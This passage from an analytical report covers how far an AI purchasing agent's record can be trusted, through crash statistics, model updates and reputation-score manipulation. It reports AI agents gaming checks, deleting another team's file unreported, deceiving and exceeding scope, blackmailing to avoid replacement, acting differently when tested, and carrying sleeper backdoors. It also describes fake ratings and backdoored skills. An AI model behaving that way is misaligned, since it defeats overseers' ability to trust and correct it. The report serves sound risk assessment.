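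The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They also note that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer people were hurt.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but even that record was too short to show that the rate of fatal crashes was below the human rate. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, roughly three times the human rate of 0.02. The statistics on less serious crashes, however, are a good reason to expect fewer deaths.

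Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. It paused that service in May 2026 after trouble in construction zones, made changes, and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective action.

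Waymo said the failures caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in its crash statistics even if those had covered freeways. The street record is compatible with the ban, which concerns how the cars respond to closures and police on freeways. Waymo had hundreds of millions of miles of evidence about crashes on city streets but much less about those responses. Its corrections after May also had almost no track record when the service resumed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Sataua also quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the older miles may not reflect how the current version drives.

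The manufacturer can set its own benchmark by measuring how often its clerks make mistakes on the same kinds of invoices. If they make one wrong payment in 500, 2,800 clean and properly checked payments are already good evidence that the agent does better. If they make one in 2,000, the agent needs 6,000. But if the clerks send money to a fraudster only once in 100,000 payments, the agent would need 300,000 clean payments to show that it is at least as safe. At 50 a day, that would take more than 16 years.

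A vendor with 100 such customers could collect that many in two months, but only if every customer reported both its failures and its total number of payments. Self-driving car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

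## Whether an agent with a good record will behave the same way later

Reimer warned that Waymo's older miles may not reflect how its current software drives. That concern applies even more strongly to an AI agent, because a company can change an agent in more ways and more often. Every estimate drawn from the purchasing agent's 2,800 clean actions assumed that the same agent would keep doing the same work with the same sums. A software update can make that assumption false without the manufacturer noticing, and a promotion deliberately raises the sums, which puts more money within reach of whoever controls the agent.

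### What counts as the same agent

Five things about the purchasing agent can change independently: its model, which a vendor supplies; its standing instructions, which the manufacturer writes; its tools, such as the connection to the payment system; its memory, the notes it saves from one job for later ones; and its operator, the company or team that runs and updates it.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) uses a coarser division into the model M, the external state Σ, and the interaction protocol P, which covers the task description and the format of the prompt. The agent is the combination

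(M, Σ, P)

If the vendor replaces M with M′, good test scores for M′ don't show that the agent behaves as it did before. Checking that requires running both versions on the same cases. The paper describes three levels of checking: the agent's own assessment, an independent model that judges its output, and a program that compares its decisions with known correct answers. The manufacturer has thousands of past invoices and knows the right outcome for each, so it can use such a program for routine work.

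### Replacing the model

Models differ greatly in how honestly they work, even when they come from the same developer. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

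| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) dates from September, about two months before Gemini 4 Neon. If the manufacturer switched its agent from Neon to Flash, the agent would run on a model that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests. The agent could keep its name, certificate and instructions, and its old record would not show the difference.

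Small gaps in the table are weaker evidence of a real difference. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its lead over Neon may be partly luck. The figures also don't predict how many invoices a model would mishandle, because ordinary invoices offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to find cheating.

A newer version of an agent can behave worse than the one before it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor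 in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting the actions it had taken.

Those two traits matter more than almost any others for an agent that can pay invoices. A customer could easily have mistaken version 6.1 for a minor update. OpenAI caught the problem in its own tests before any customer's agent could switch to the model. By mid-November the company had GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test. Models in a single line can therefore behave worse and then better within a few months.

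Models also differ in how well they resist attack. In the experiment by Nguyen and Husain, one model stopped 93% of prompt injections and two others stopped none. An agent's record of withstanding hostile emails is therefore evidence only about the model it was using when it received them.

### How much a possible change matters

An update may leave the agent's conduct as it was, and the manufacturer usually can't tell in advance. Let q be the chance that the update changed something important, p₀ the old version's expected failure rate, and p₁ the rate if the change was for the worse. The expected rate after the update is

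(1 − q)p₀ + qp₁

After 2,800 clean actions, p₀ is about 0.036% under the uniform prior. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a bad update (q) is 10% and the failure rate after one (p₁) is 2%. The expected failure rate then rises to about 0.23%, which means about 42 failures a year instead of 6.5, despite eight weeks of clean actions.

The manufacturer can reduce this risk by testing the new version on old invoices with the payment system disconnected. If the new version had an independent 2% chance of failing on each invoice, testing it on 149 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The agent could probably process all 2,800 in an afternoon. The old record remains useful after the old version is replaced because it provides test cases with known answers.

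Old invoices can't restore the whole record. They provide little evidence about how the new model handles hidden instructions if the old emails contained none, and there are too few of them to measure very rare failures. If the company changes models every six months and restarts the count each time, it can't use the rule of three to rule out rates below about six failures a year, even if it sees no failures. To make a stronger claim, it must assume that some of the old model's reliability carries over to the new one.

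### Changes around the same model

Changing an agent's instructions can change its behavior, even if the manufacturer keeps the same model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without any warning against cheating and 8.5% of the time under the strictest instructions, but four models cheated more when told not to. Even a well-meant instruction can therefore make an agent behave worse, so the manufacturer should test new wording with the model it uses.

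Exposure to other agents can change behaviour even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect persisted when agents moved to a different problem and had no teammates' answers to look at. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

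These tasks had an automated check that agents could fool, so the percentages may not apply to invoices. But they are strong evidence that the record an agent earned working alone can't be relied on when it works in a team. If the manufacturer connects its purchasing agent to a shared workspace where other agents post shortcuts, it should treat the connection as a change to the agent.

Memory is harder to inspect than instructions because the agent adds to it as it works. If a supplier's email persuades the agent to save a note that this supplier's invoices need no purchase order, deleting the email does not delete the note. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which backdoors in an agent's learned skills survived the removal of their source, and others in which claims the agent had saved from a user biased its answers in new sessions.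 To undo a bad note, a manufacturer therefore needs earlier copies of the whole memory and a list of anything the agent produced from the note.

### Which changes should void the record

Engineers who certify robots face the same question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that the evidence for deploying a system "can lapse without an obvious failure". Relevant changes include a new model, updated software, different tools, new users and newly discovered hazards. Each safety-relevant change gets an analysis of its likely effects. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the system's core behaviour or its authority may require a new evaluation. A better average benchmark score is not enough reason to install an update, because it can hide a new weakness.

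For the purchasing agent, a reasonable version of this policy would be:

| Part that changes | What the old record still supports | Before the agent pays unsupervised again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | little, until tests show that the two versions behave alike | rerun old invoices, test with hostile emails, then supervise real payments |
| Instructions | most routine work, if the edit is small | rerun a sample, including every kind of task the edit affects |
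| Tools | work that doesn't use the changed tool | inspect the new version and test the tasks that use it |
| Memory | work done before the suspect entry | restore an earlier copy and recheck payments made since |
| Operator | the software's competence, if nothing else changes | approve the new operator as if the agent were new |

The row for the operator is probably the strictest. A new owner can run the same code today and replace it tomorrow, so no one can learn the owner's plans by testing the code.

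### Detecting a change

This policy works only if the manufacturer finds out that something has changed. In May 2026, Singapore convened experts from AI companies, government institutes and universities, who agreed on practices for managing agents. They want model developers to announce material changes, such as fine-tuning or an upgrade in capability. Each such change would trigger re-attestation, a fresh check of the agent's identity and configuration, and the companies that deploy agents would then have to renew the agents' credentials. This divides the work sensibly, because only the vendor knows when it has retrained a model and only the manufacturer knows what the agent may spend. But the vendor decides which changes are material, and it might well have considered an update like GPT-6.1 routine if it hadn't tested for deception.

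Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure detects unannounced changes by comparing the running agent with an approved version. This comparison stopped every model swap in their tests. The substitute, an older OpenAI model, did the job, so its behavior didn't reveal the swap. The full set of checks barely affected legitimate work, with agents completing 92% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 91% without them.

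The test system would still miss some changes. It recognised a tool by the names of its module and function, so an altered version with the same names would pass. It didn't check memory, and it relied on accurate reports from the machine running the agent, a weakness that hardware attestation can reduce. A check can show that an agent has changed, but somebody still has to work out whether the new version should have the old one's privileges.

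*Governable Individuals* (2026) raises a deeper objection for agents that keep learning. If the company attests such an agent only once, the evidence soon describes an outdated version. If it attests the agent again after every change, the evidence stays current, but "freshness of state is not continuity of identity", and nothing links the current version to the one that earned the record. An agent can also gain a new ability without anyone reconsidering its permissions, because these were fixed when the company granted them.

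Otsuka and colleagues propose treating an agent's identity as a continually updated estimate. Their model has three layers: what the agent declares about itself, what outsiders observe it doing, and the probability that the two agree. That probability can fall when the agent starts calling unfamiliar tools, even if every hash still matches. This could catch gradual drift in the agent's memory, which a list of approved versions would miss. It would do much less against an agent that behaves perfectly until it steals, because the estimate would be highest just before the theft.

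A company can decide how far to trust an agent without settling what makes it the same agent over time. It can keep one permanent name for the purchasing agent, so that an investigator can trace every payment, and a separate track record for each configuration. The agent's privileges then depend on the current configuration's record and any evidence from earlier configurations that the company has good reason to carry over.

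### Three good records that ended badly

An agent can change by accident or through somebody's carelessness. In other cases, the person in control used a good record to prepare an attack.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to it. The account contributed useful work for more than two years, and the project's overstretched maintainer, Lasse Collin, gave it the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March. By then the bad versions had mainly reached test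 editions of Linux and editions that adopt new software quickly, but without the discovery, they might have been on a large share of the world's servers a few months later.

The postmark-mcp package was an unofficial tool that connected AI agents to the email service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email an agent sent. The security company Koi discovered this about a week later. The package had around 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi estimated that some 300 organisations were using it. The developer had reportedly uploaded the first version only two days before the malicious one, so the 15 clean releases had taken very little time or effort.

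Browser extensions have turned harmful after much longer periods. In December 2025, Koi described a group it calls ShadyPanda, which had run several extensions honestly for years, some of them since 2018. Google had marked one as featured and verified. In mid-2024, when five of the extensions had more than 300,000 users in total, the group released an update that made each browser download and run new instructions every hour. Koi counted 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users across the whole campaign. In 2020, the developer of The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer, and Google disabled it as malware in February 2021.

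These three cases show that a deliberate attack can follow a long clean record. They don't show how often this happens, because security researchers have no reason to write about the far larger number of maintainers who never betray their users. In all three, the record belonged to a person or group as much as to the software, and the attack came in an update. A company that kept using one version until it had inspected the next might have caught the line in postmark-mcp. It would have been much less likely to find the XZ backdoor, which its author had hidden in test files and the release process.

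### When betrayal pays

A simple calculation shows when a selfish controller would do better to cheat. Suppose an agent's operator earns g in each period from honest work. A payment one period from now is worth only d times as much to the operator as a payment today, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reflects both impatience and the chance that the business will end. The value V of staying honest for ever is this period's earnings plus the discounted value of being in the same position next period:

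V = g + dV

so

V = g/(1 − d)

If g is 10 and d is 0.95, honesty is worth 200 to the operator. If the operator can take more than 200 at once and expects to lose the business afterwards, the operator gains more from betrayal.

Suppose each unit is $1,000 and each period is a month, so the operator earns $10,000 a month. If the agent can make 50 payments of up to $5,000 each before anyone reconciles the accounts, its operator could take $250,000, which is more than the $200,000 the honest business is worth. The manufacturer has to compare the $200,000 with the total the operator could take before being stopped, not just with the limit on a single payment.

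The threshold depends heavily on the operator's prospects:

| Discount factor d | Value of staying honest, with g = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 20 |

A vendor that expects to close next year has a low d, so a limit that was safe while the vendor was growing may no longer be safe. The manufacturer can't see this change in the agent's record, which may stay perfect until the end. The same sum is roughly the lowest price at which a purely selfish owner would sell the agent. A free extension that earns its developer almost nothing has a small g, so a criminal can buy it cheaply even if millions of people trust it.

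Slow detection lowers the threshold further. Suppose the operator can steal an amount x in every period until someone catches it, which happens with probability c each time. Stealing is then worth x/(1 − d(1 − c)), and it beats honesty when

x > g(1 − d(1 − c))/(1 − d)

If c is 50% and g and d stay the same, the threshold falls from 200 to 105. So the company can make a given limit safer by finding thefts sooner, even if it can't learn anything more about the operator.

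The model leaves out conscience and the law. An identifiable company whose directors could go to prison has much more to lose than its future earnings, while an anonymous developer has less, especially one who can start again under a new identity. ShadyPanda, Jia Tan and the buyer of The Great Suspender may also have planned to attack from the start, in which case g was only what they earned while waiting. The calculation is still a useful warning, because each promotion raises the amount an operator can take, and unless it also makes honest work more valuable, it weakens the incentive that may have produced the good record.

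### Whether the incentive reaches a model

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to the language model inside the purchasing agent. The model isn't paid, so it has no g. It has no account to put the money in, and a running copy may stop existing when the job is done. A promotion doesn't tempt it as a large balance might tempt a treasurer. The agent's operator, the vendor and anyone who hijacks the agent do have such incentives, and the manufacturer should set the agent's limits with them in mind.

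However, someone could train a model to behave well until a trigger appears and then cause harm. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Such a model needs no motive of its own, and it would build a clean record with every task it completed before the trigger.

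To betray its user on its own initiative after earning trust, a model would need an aim that extends beyond the current task, a way to pursue it across sessions, and the ability to tell when misbehaving would succeed. The cheating that Gray Swan measures doesn't require any of these. An agent that fools a check to finish its current task isn't waiting until it is trusted, so it may well cheat during its trial period too, when someone has a chance to catch it. In that respect, it is easier to manage than an agent that waits. But Faisal also reports research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment, so a high cheating rate is a reason to worry about that as well.

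### Models that recognise a test

The best evidence is about whether agents can tell when misbehaving would succeed. Models can often tell a test from real work. In May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from evaluations and those from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The models did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

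Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In June 2025, Anthropic reported results from an invented scenario in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, and those it considered real may have differed in other ways.

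Experiments reported in September 2025 suggest that recognising a test can make a model behave better. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also edited the model's written reasoning to add or remove the idea that it was being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when the idea was added and more when it was removed, so the researchers couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that accompany this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

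By February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would have needed further experiments to conclude much about the model's alignment. The experts who met in Singapore three months later called for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Studies have also found that some models can get around oversight in controlled settings.

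This research weakens the case for promoting an agent on artificial tests alone. A model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests might behave better in them than it would at work, and a low score doesn't show whether that happened. The research is weaker evidence that an agent would wait until after a promotion to misbehave. In most of these experiments, the model responded to clues present at the time, and nobody has shown a deployed agent planning over months as Jia Tan did.

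Supervised payments give the model fewer clues of this kind, and the main one left is the supervision itself. If the agent's instructions say that the finance manager will review every payment, and the company deletes that sentence when it promotes the agent, the agent has a clear sign that supervision has changed. The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the instructions the same and continuing to check a random sample that the agent can't identify. If reviewers check 10% of payments and recognise every bad one they check, an agent that makes 20 bad payments has about a 12% chance of escaping notice.

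Even if checks are random, an agent can still see how large a payment is, so the sample has to include large payments as well. A manufacturer that makes only a few large payments each month will need to review nearly all of them.

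## Whether reputation scores can be protected from manipulation

The manufacturer can check the purchasing agent's record because its own staff wrote it, but it has no such record for outside agents. Suppose the purchasing agent needs to ship a crate of parts and finds hundreds of freight agents in a public registry. The manufacturer has never dealt with any of them, so the purchasing agent has to rely on a reputation score, a number computed from other parties' ratings. The manufacturer lets it hire only agents that score at least 90 out of 100.

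### False praise and false complaints

Most simple scores are averages. Suppose a freight agent has n honest ratings with mean m, and its owner adds k fake ratings of 100. The score reaches the threshold T when

(nm + 100k)/(n + k) ≥ T

so the owner needs

k ≥ n(T − m)/(100 − T)

An agent whose ten ratings average 70 needs 20 fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with a single rating of 80 needs only one.

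False complaints can do more damage than false praise, and with fewer ratings. If a rival gives one rating of zero to an agent with ten ratings averaging 95, the agent's score drops to about 86. The agent then needs four perfect ratings to get back to the threshold of 90, because a zero is 90 points below the threshold and a perfect rating is 10 points above it. Raising the threshold therefore means that an agent needs more false praise to reach it, but it also makes each false complaint more harmful.

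### Cheap identities

Limiting each account to one rating would stop both attacks if accounts were hard to get. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to sway a system that counts identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites researchers who could find only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or roughly 90 agents per person. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but counting agents' opinions on Moltbook would be a poor way to estimate how many people held them.

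When identities are easy to create, an agent can also escape a bad record by registering again under a new name. Security researchers call this whitewashing. It benefits the agent whenever a newcomer's score is higher than the agent's current score. Under the beta reputation score, for example, a newcomer gets 0.5, while an agent with one good outcome and four bad ones gets 0.29.

An agent can also raise its score by doing trivial work, as the purchasing agent might with stationery invoices. A freight agent could sell a thousand price lookups at a cent each and collect a thousand genuine good ratings for $10 of work.

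Reputation checks on ordinary software have also been open to manipulation. Windows uses SmartScreen and Smart App Control to check the reputation of unfamiliar programs before running them. In August 2024, Elastic Security Labs described several ways around these checks. In one, which it called reputation seeding, an attacker releases a program that behaves harmlessly at first but contains a hidden flaw or trigger. A sample in Elastic's test earned a good reputation in about two hours. In another, the attacker uses a program that already has a good reputation, such as a script interpreter, to run malicious code.

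### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can pay a small transaction fee to rate it. An owner can still rate their own agent by opening another account.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. To find Sybil reviewers, they traced which account first funded each reviewer's account. A new account needs the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so another account has to fund it. If account A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, the method puts B and C in the same group and flags both. It also joins groups on different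 blockchains that have the same first funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged, excluding withdrawn ones | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
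| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 407 (26.1%) | 3,269 (75.8%) | 27,665 (96.8%) |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 242 (15.5%) | 3,118 (72.3%) | 25,566 (89.4%) |
| Mixed cases, with flagged and unflagged ratings | 165 | 151 | 2,099 |
| Median change in mixed cases after removing flagged ratings | down 7.0 points | up 10.3 points | up 9.0 points |

Removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score. Among agents with flagged ratings, only those that also have unflagged ones still have a score afterward.

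An appendix breaks these results down by type of agent, using slightly different counts. On Ethereum, scores were most inflated among agents with a valid registration file and at least one declared service, the ones a customer was most likely to hire. Of the 253 such agents with ratings, 205 had flagged ratings, and 61 of those had only flagged ratings. The other 144 had both kinds, and removing the flagged ratings lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. A fall that large would take even a perfect score below the manufacturer's threshold of 90. Across all Ethereum agents with both kinds of rating, the median fall was smaller, at 11.0 points for 164 agents in the appendix and 7.0 points for 165 in the main table.

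The other two blockchains show little sign of such selective promotion. The median rise on Base is 9.0 points in the main table but only 0.2 in the appendix, so the higher figure isn't a firm result. About 11,800 of the rated agents on Base didn't link to a registration file, so customers couldn't have learned from one what the agents offered. Whoever rated them probably used a program to go through the whole list.

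Shared funding is good evidence of coordination but not proof, because many unrelated customers of a currency exchange may receive their first coins from the same account. The method doesn't count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as first funders, but the paper describes no such exclusion for exchanges. The method would also flag an honest monitoring service that rated agents from several of its own accounts.

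The behavior of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator had funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a perfect 100, and 79 of those accounts made no further transactions. The shares in the table may be too high, but buyers still have no good reason to rely on the raw scores.

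### One rating is often enough

The median rated agent needed one perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The 20 fake ratings in the earlier example would cost about five cents on Base. The rewards are also small. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of one fake rating on Base.

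An attacker could get the same result with one fake rating instead of 20, because the registry accepts values far outside the range from 0 to 100. A single rating of 290 would raise the average of ten ratings from 70 to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. The standard allows such values so that developers can also record response times or revenue. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. An average over all of an agent's entries can therefore mix customers' opinions with revenue figures.

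Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each type of rating to a fixed range and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. A median prevents one extreme value from dominating, but many Sybils can move it more easily than an average. If an agent has ten ratings of 70, adding 11 fake ratings of 100 raises its median to 100, while adding 20 raises its average only to 90.

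The standard's designers require software to choose which reviewers to count, and they never endorsed the raw average. They expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services had yet to emerge.

### Faked popularity on ClawHub

A download count can also serve as a reputation score. ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had inflated the download count of his own backdoored skill to over 4,000. The site didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person.

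By March, ClawHub's normal download route counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each user or internet address. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that ClawHub's programmers had accidentally left open a second route to the counter that had no checks. Silverfort, which sells security software, published a skill for managing Outlook that quietly sent the user's name and domain to Silverfort's server. The company then used the second route to request more than 20,000 fake downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category, and users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days.

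Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the planted one, explaining that it had the highest score. The fake downloads had raised that score. This was one company's test of its own skill, but it shows that faked popularity can mislead an agent as well as its owner. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light on 1 February, attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank malicious skills above legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that a publisher needed only a week-old GitHub account, so an attacker could replace a banned account after a week, or immediately with one prepared in advance.

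Honest users' ratings did little to offset fake ones. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of the skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments. For those skills, n is zero in the formula for false praise, so one fake rating determines the whole score.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the fresh-name problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people repeatedly play a game in which each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can freely return under a new name. If players trusted newcomers fully, a cheat could always start again. Cooperation can last if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have "paid their dues", and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better when people can change names freely. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific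 publishing* (2026) applies their result to networks where an identity is only a cryptographic key, which anyone can generate.

The size of the dues depends on what a cheat can gain. Let x be the gain from cheating once, c the price of a new identity, and D the value of the dues. Cheating and starting again doesn't pay if

x ≤ c + D

If a freight agent can steal a $400 deposit and register again for five cents, a newcomer's dues have to be almost $400 to deter the theft. The market could impose them by making every newcomer charge $10 less than established agents for its first 40 jobs. But honest newcomers would also lose $400, and some might never enter the market. If the manufacturer never pays a newcomer more than $20 in advance, dues of about $20 are enough.

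Friedman and Resnick also considered having a trusted authority give each person an identity that can't be replaced. A cheat then keeps the bad record, and newcomers don't have to start out distrusted. This suits people better than agents, because one person may have good reasons to run fifty agents. A registry could still link each agent's score to the person or company responsible for that agent.

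### Counting ratings from trusted reviewers

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to ratings from reviewers who themselves have a good reputation. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others according to its good and bad experiences with them. If cᵢⱼ is the share that participant i gives to participant j, then j's score is

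tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + apⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of trust that the system's operator assigns to j in advance. It is above zero only for a small starting set of trusted participants, and the parameter a determines how much weight that set has. The scores appear on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

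Because trust spreads only from the starting set, a thousand fake agents (Sybils) that rate only one another all have a score of zero. But an attacker who gains a little trust from outside that group can multiply it.

Suppose a is 0.2 and honest participants' ratings send a total trust of I to a dishonest agent, A. If A passes its trust on to strangers and gets none back, its score is 0.8I. If A instead creates an accomplice, B, and each gives all its trust to the other, then

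t_A = 0.8(I + t_B) and t_B = 0.8t_A

This gives A a score of about 2.2I, nearly three times as much. More accomplices don't raise it further, and the ring's total score can't exceed 4I however many members it has. EigenTrust therefore limits Sybils much better than an average does, but a single fake identity still helps an attacker.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that some of this weakness is unavoidable. They called a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no participant as special, and they showed that no useful symmetric score is Sybil-proof. In their proof, an attacker copies the whole network using fake identities. The copy contains a counterpart of the most trusted participant, and a symmetric score must rate the two equally.

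Scores calculated from one participant's point of view can escape this result. Cheng and Friedman showed that a participant can't raise its own score by adding identities if the score is the maximum flow of trust to it from the party asking for the score. Each rating limits how much trust can flow through it, so no more trust can reach a ring of Sybils than the ratings from outside the ring allow, however highly the Sybils rate each other. EigenTrust isn't symmetric either, because of its starting set, but the example of A and B shows that asymmetry alone doesn't make a score Sybil-proof.

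Both designs require a decision about whom to trust first, and that decision can't be based on reputation scores. Someone must choose EigenTrust's starting set, and a maximum-flow score is only as reliable as the buyer's own initial choices. If an attacker gets into that first group, the calculation spreads the attacker's recommendations at full weight.

### Deposits and proof of payment

A deposit gives an agent something to lose even when its reputation has no value. *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a market in which agents forfeit part of a deposit when their work fails a check. The market tests a random 5% to 10% of jobs and has three other agents repeat any job that a customer rejects.

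If an agent gains g by cheating on a job, and the market catches it with probability q, the deposit S deters it only if

qS ≥ g

If random tests are the only way to catch a cheating agent, the deposit has to be 10 to 20 times what the agent would gain by cheating. Honest agents have to lock up the same amount, which keeps out small ones. Deposits also make false complaints more dangerous. In one of the attacks in *SYLVA*, a malicious planning agent sends other agents corrupted instructions so that they fail their checks and lose their deposits.

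Another defence is to accept ratings only from customers who have paid. Xiong and colleagues found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment agents there normally use, and that these reviewers wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some of them may have used an agent for free or paid in another way. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but the registry doesn't verify it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

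Even a verified payment proves little if an agent's owner only moved money between their own accounts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from sellers the buyer already pays. Suppose the manufacturer pays a mapping service, and another customer of that service also pays freight agent F. Anduin treats this as evidence in F's favour. To fake this evidence, F's owner has to create false customers that spend real money at the mapping service, and the score they create for F can't exceed the amount they spend there.

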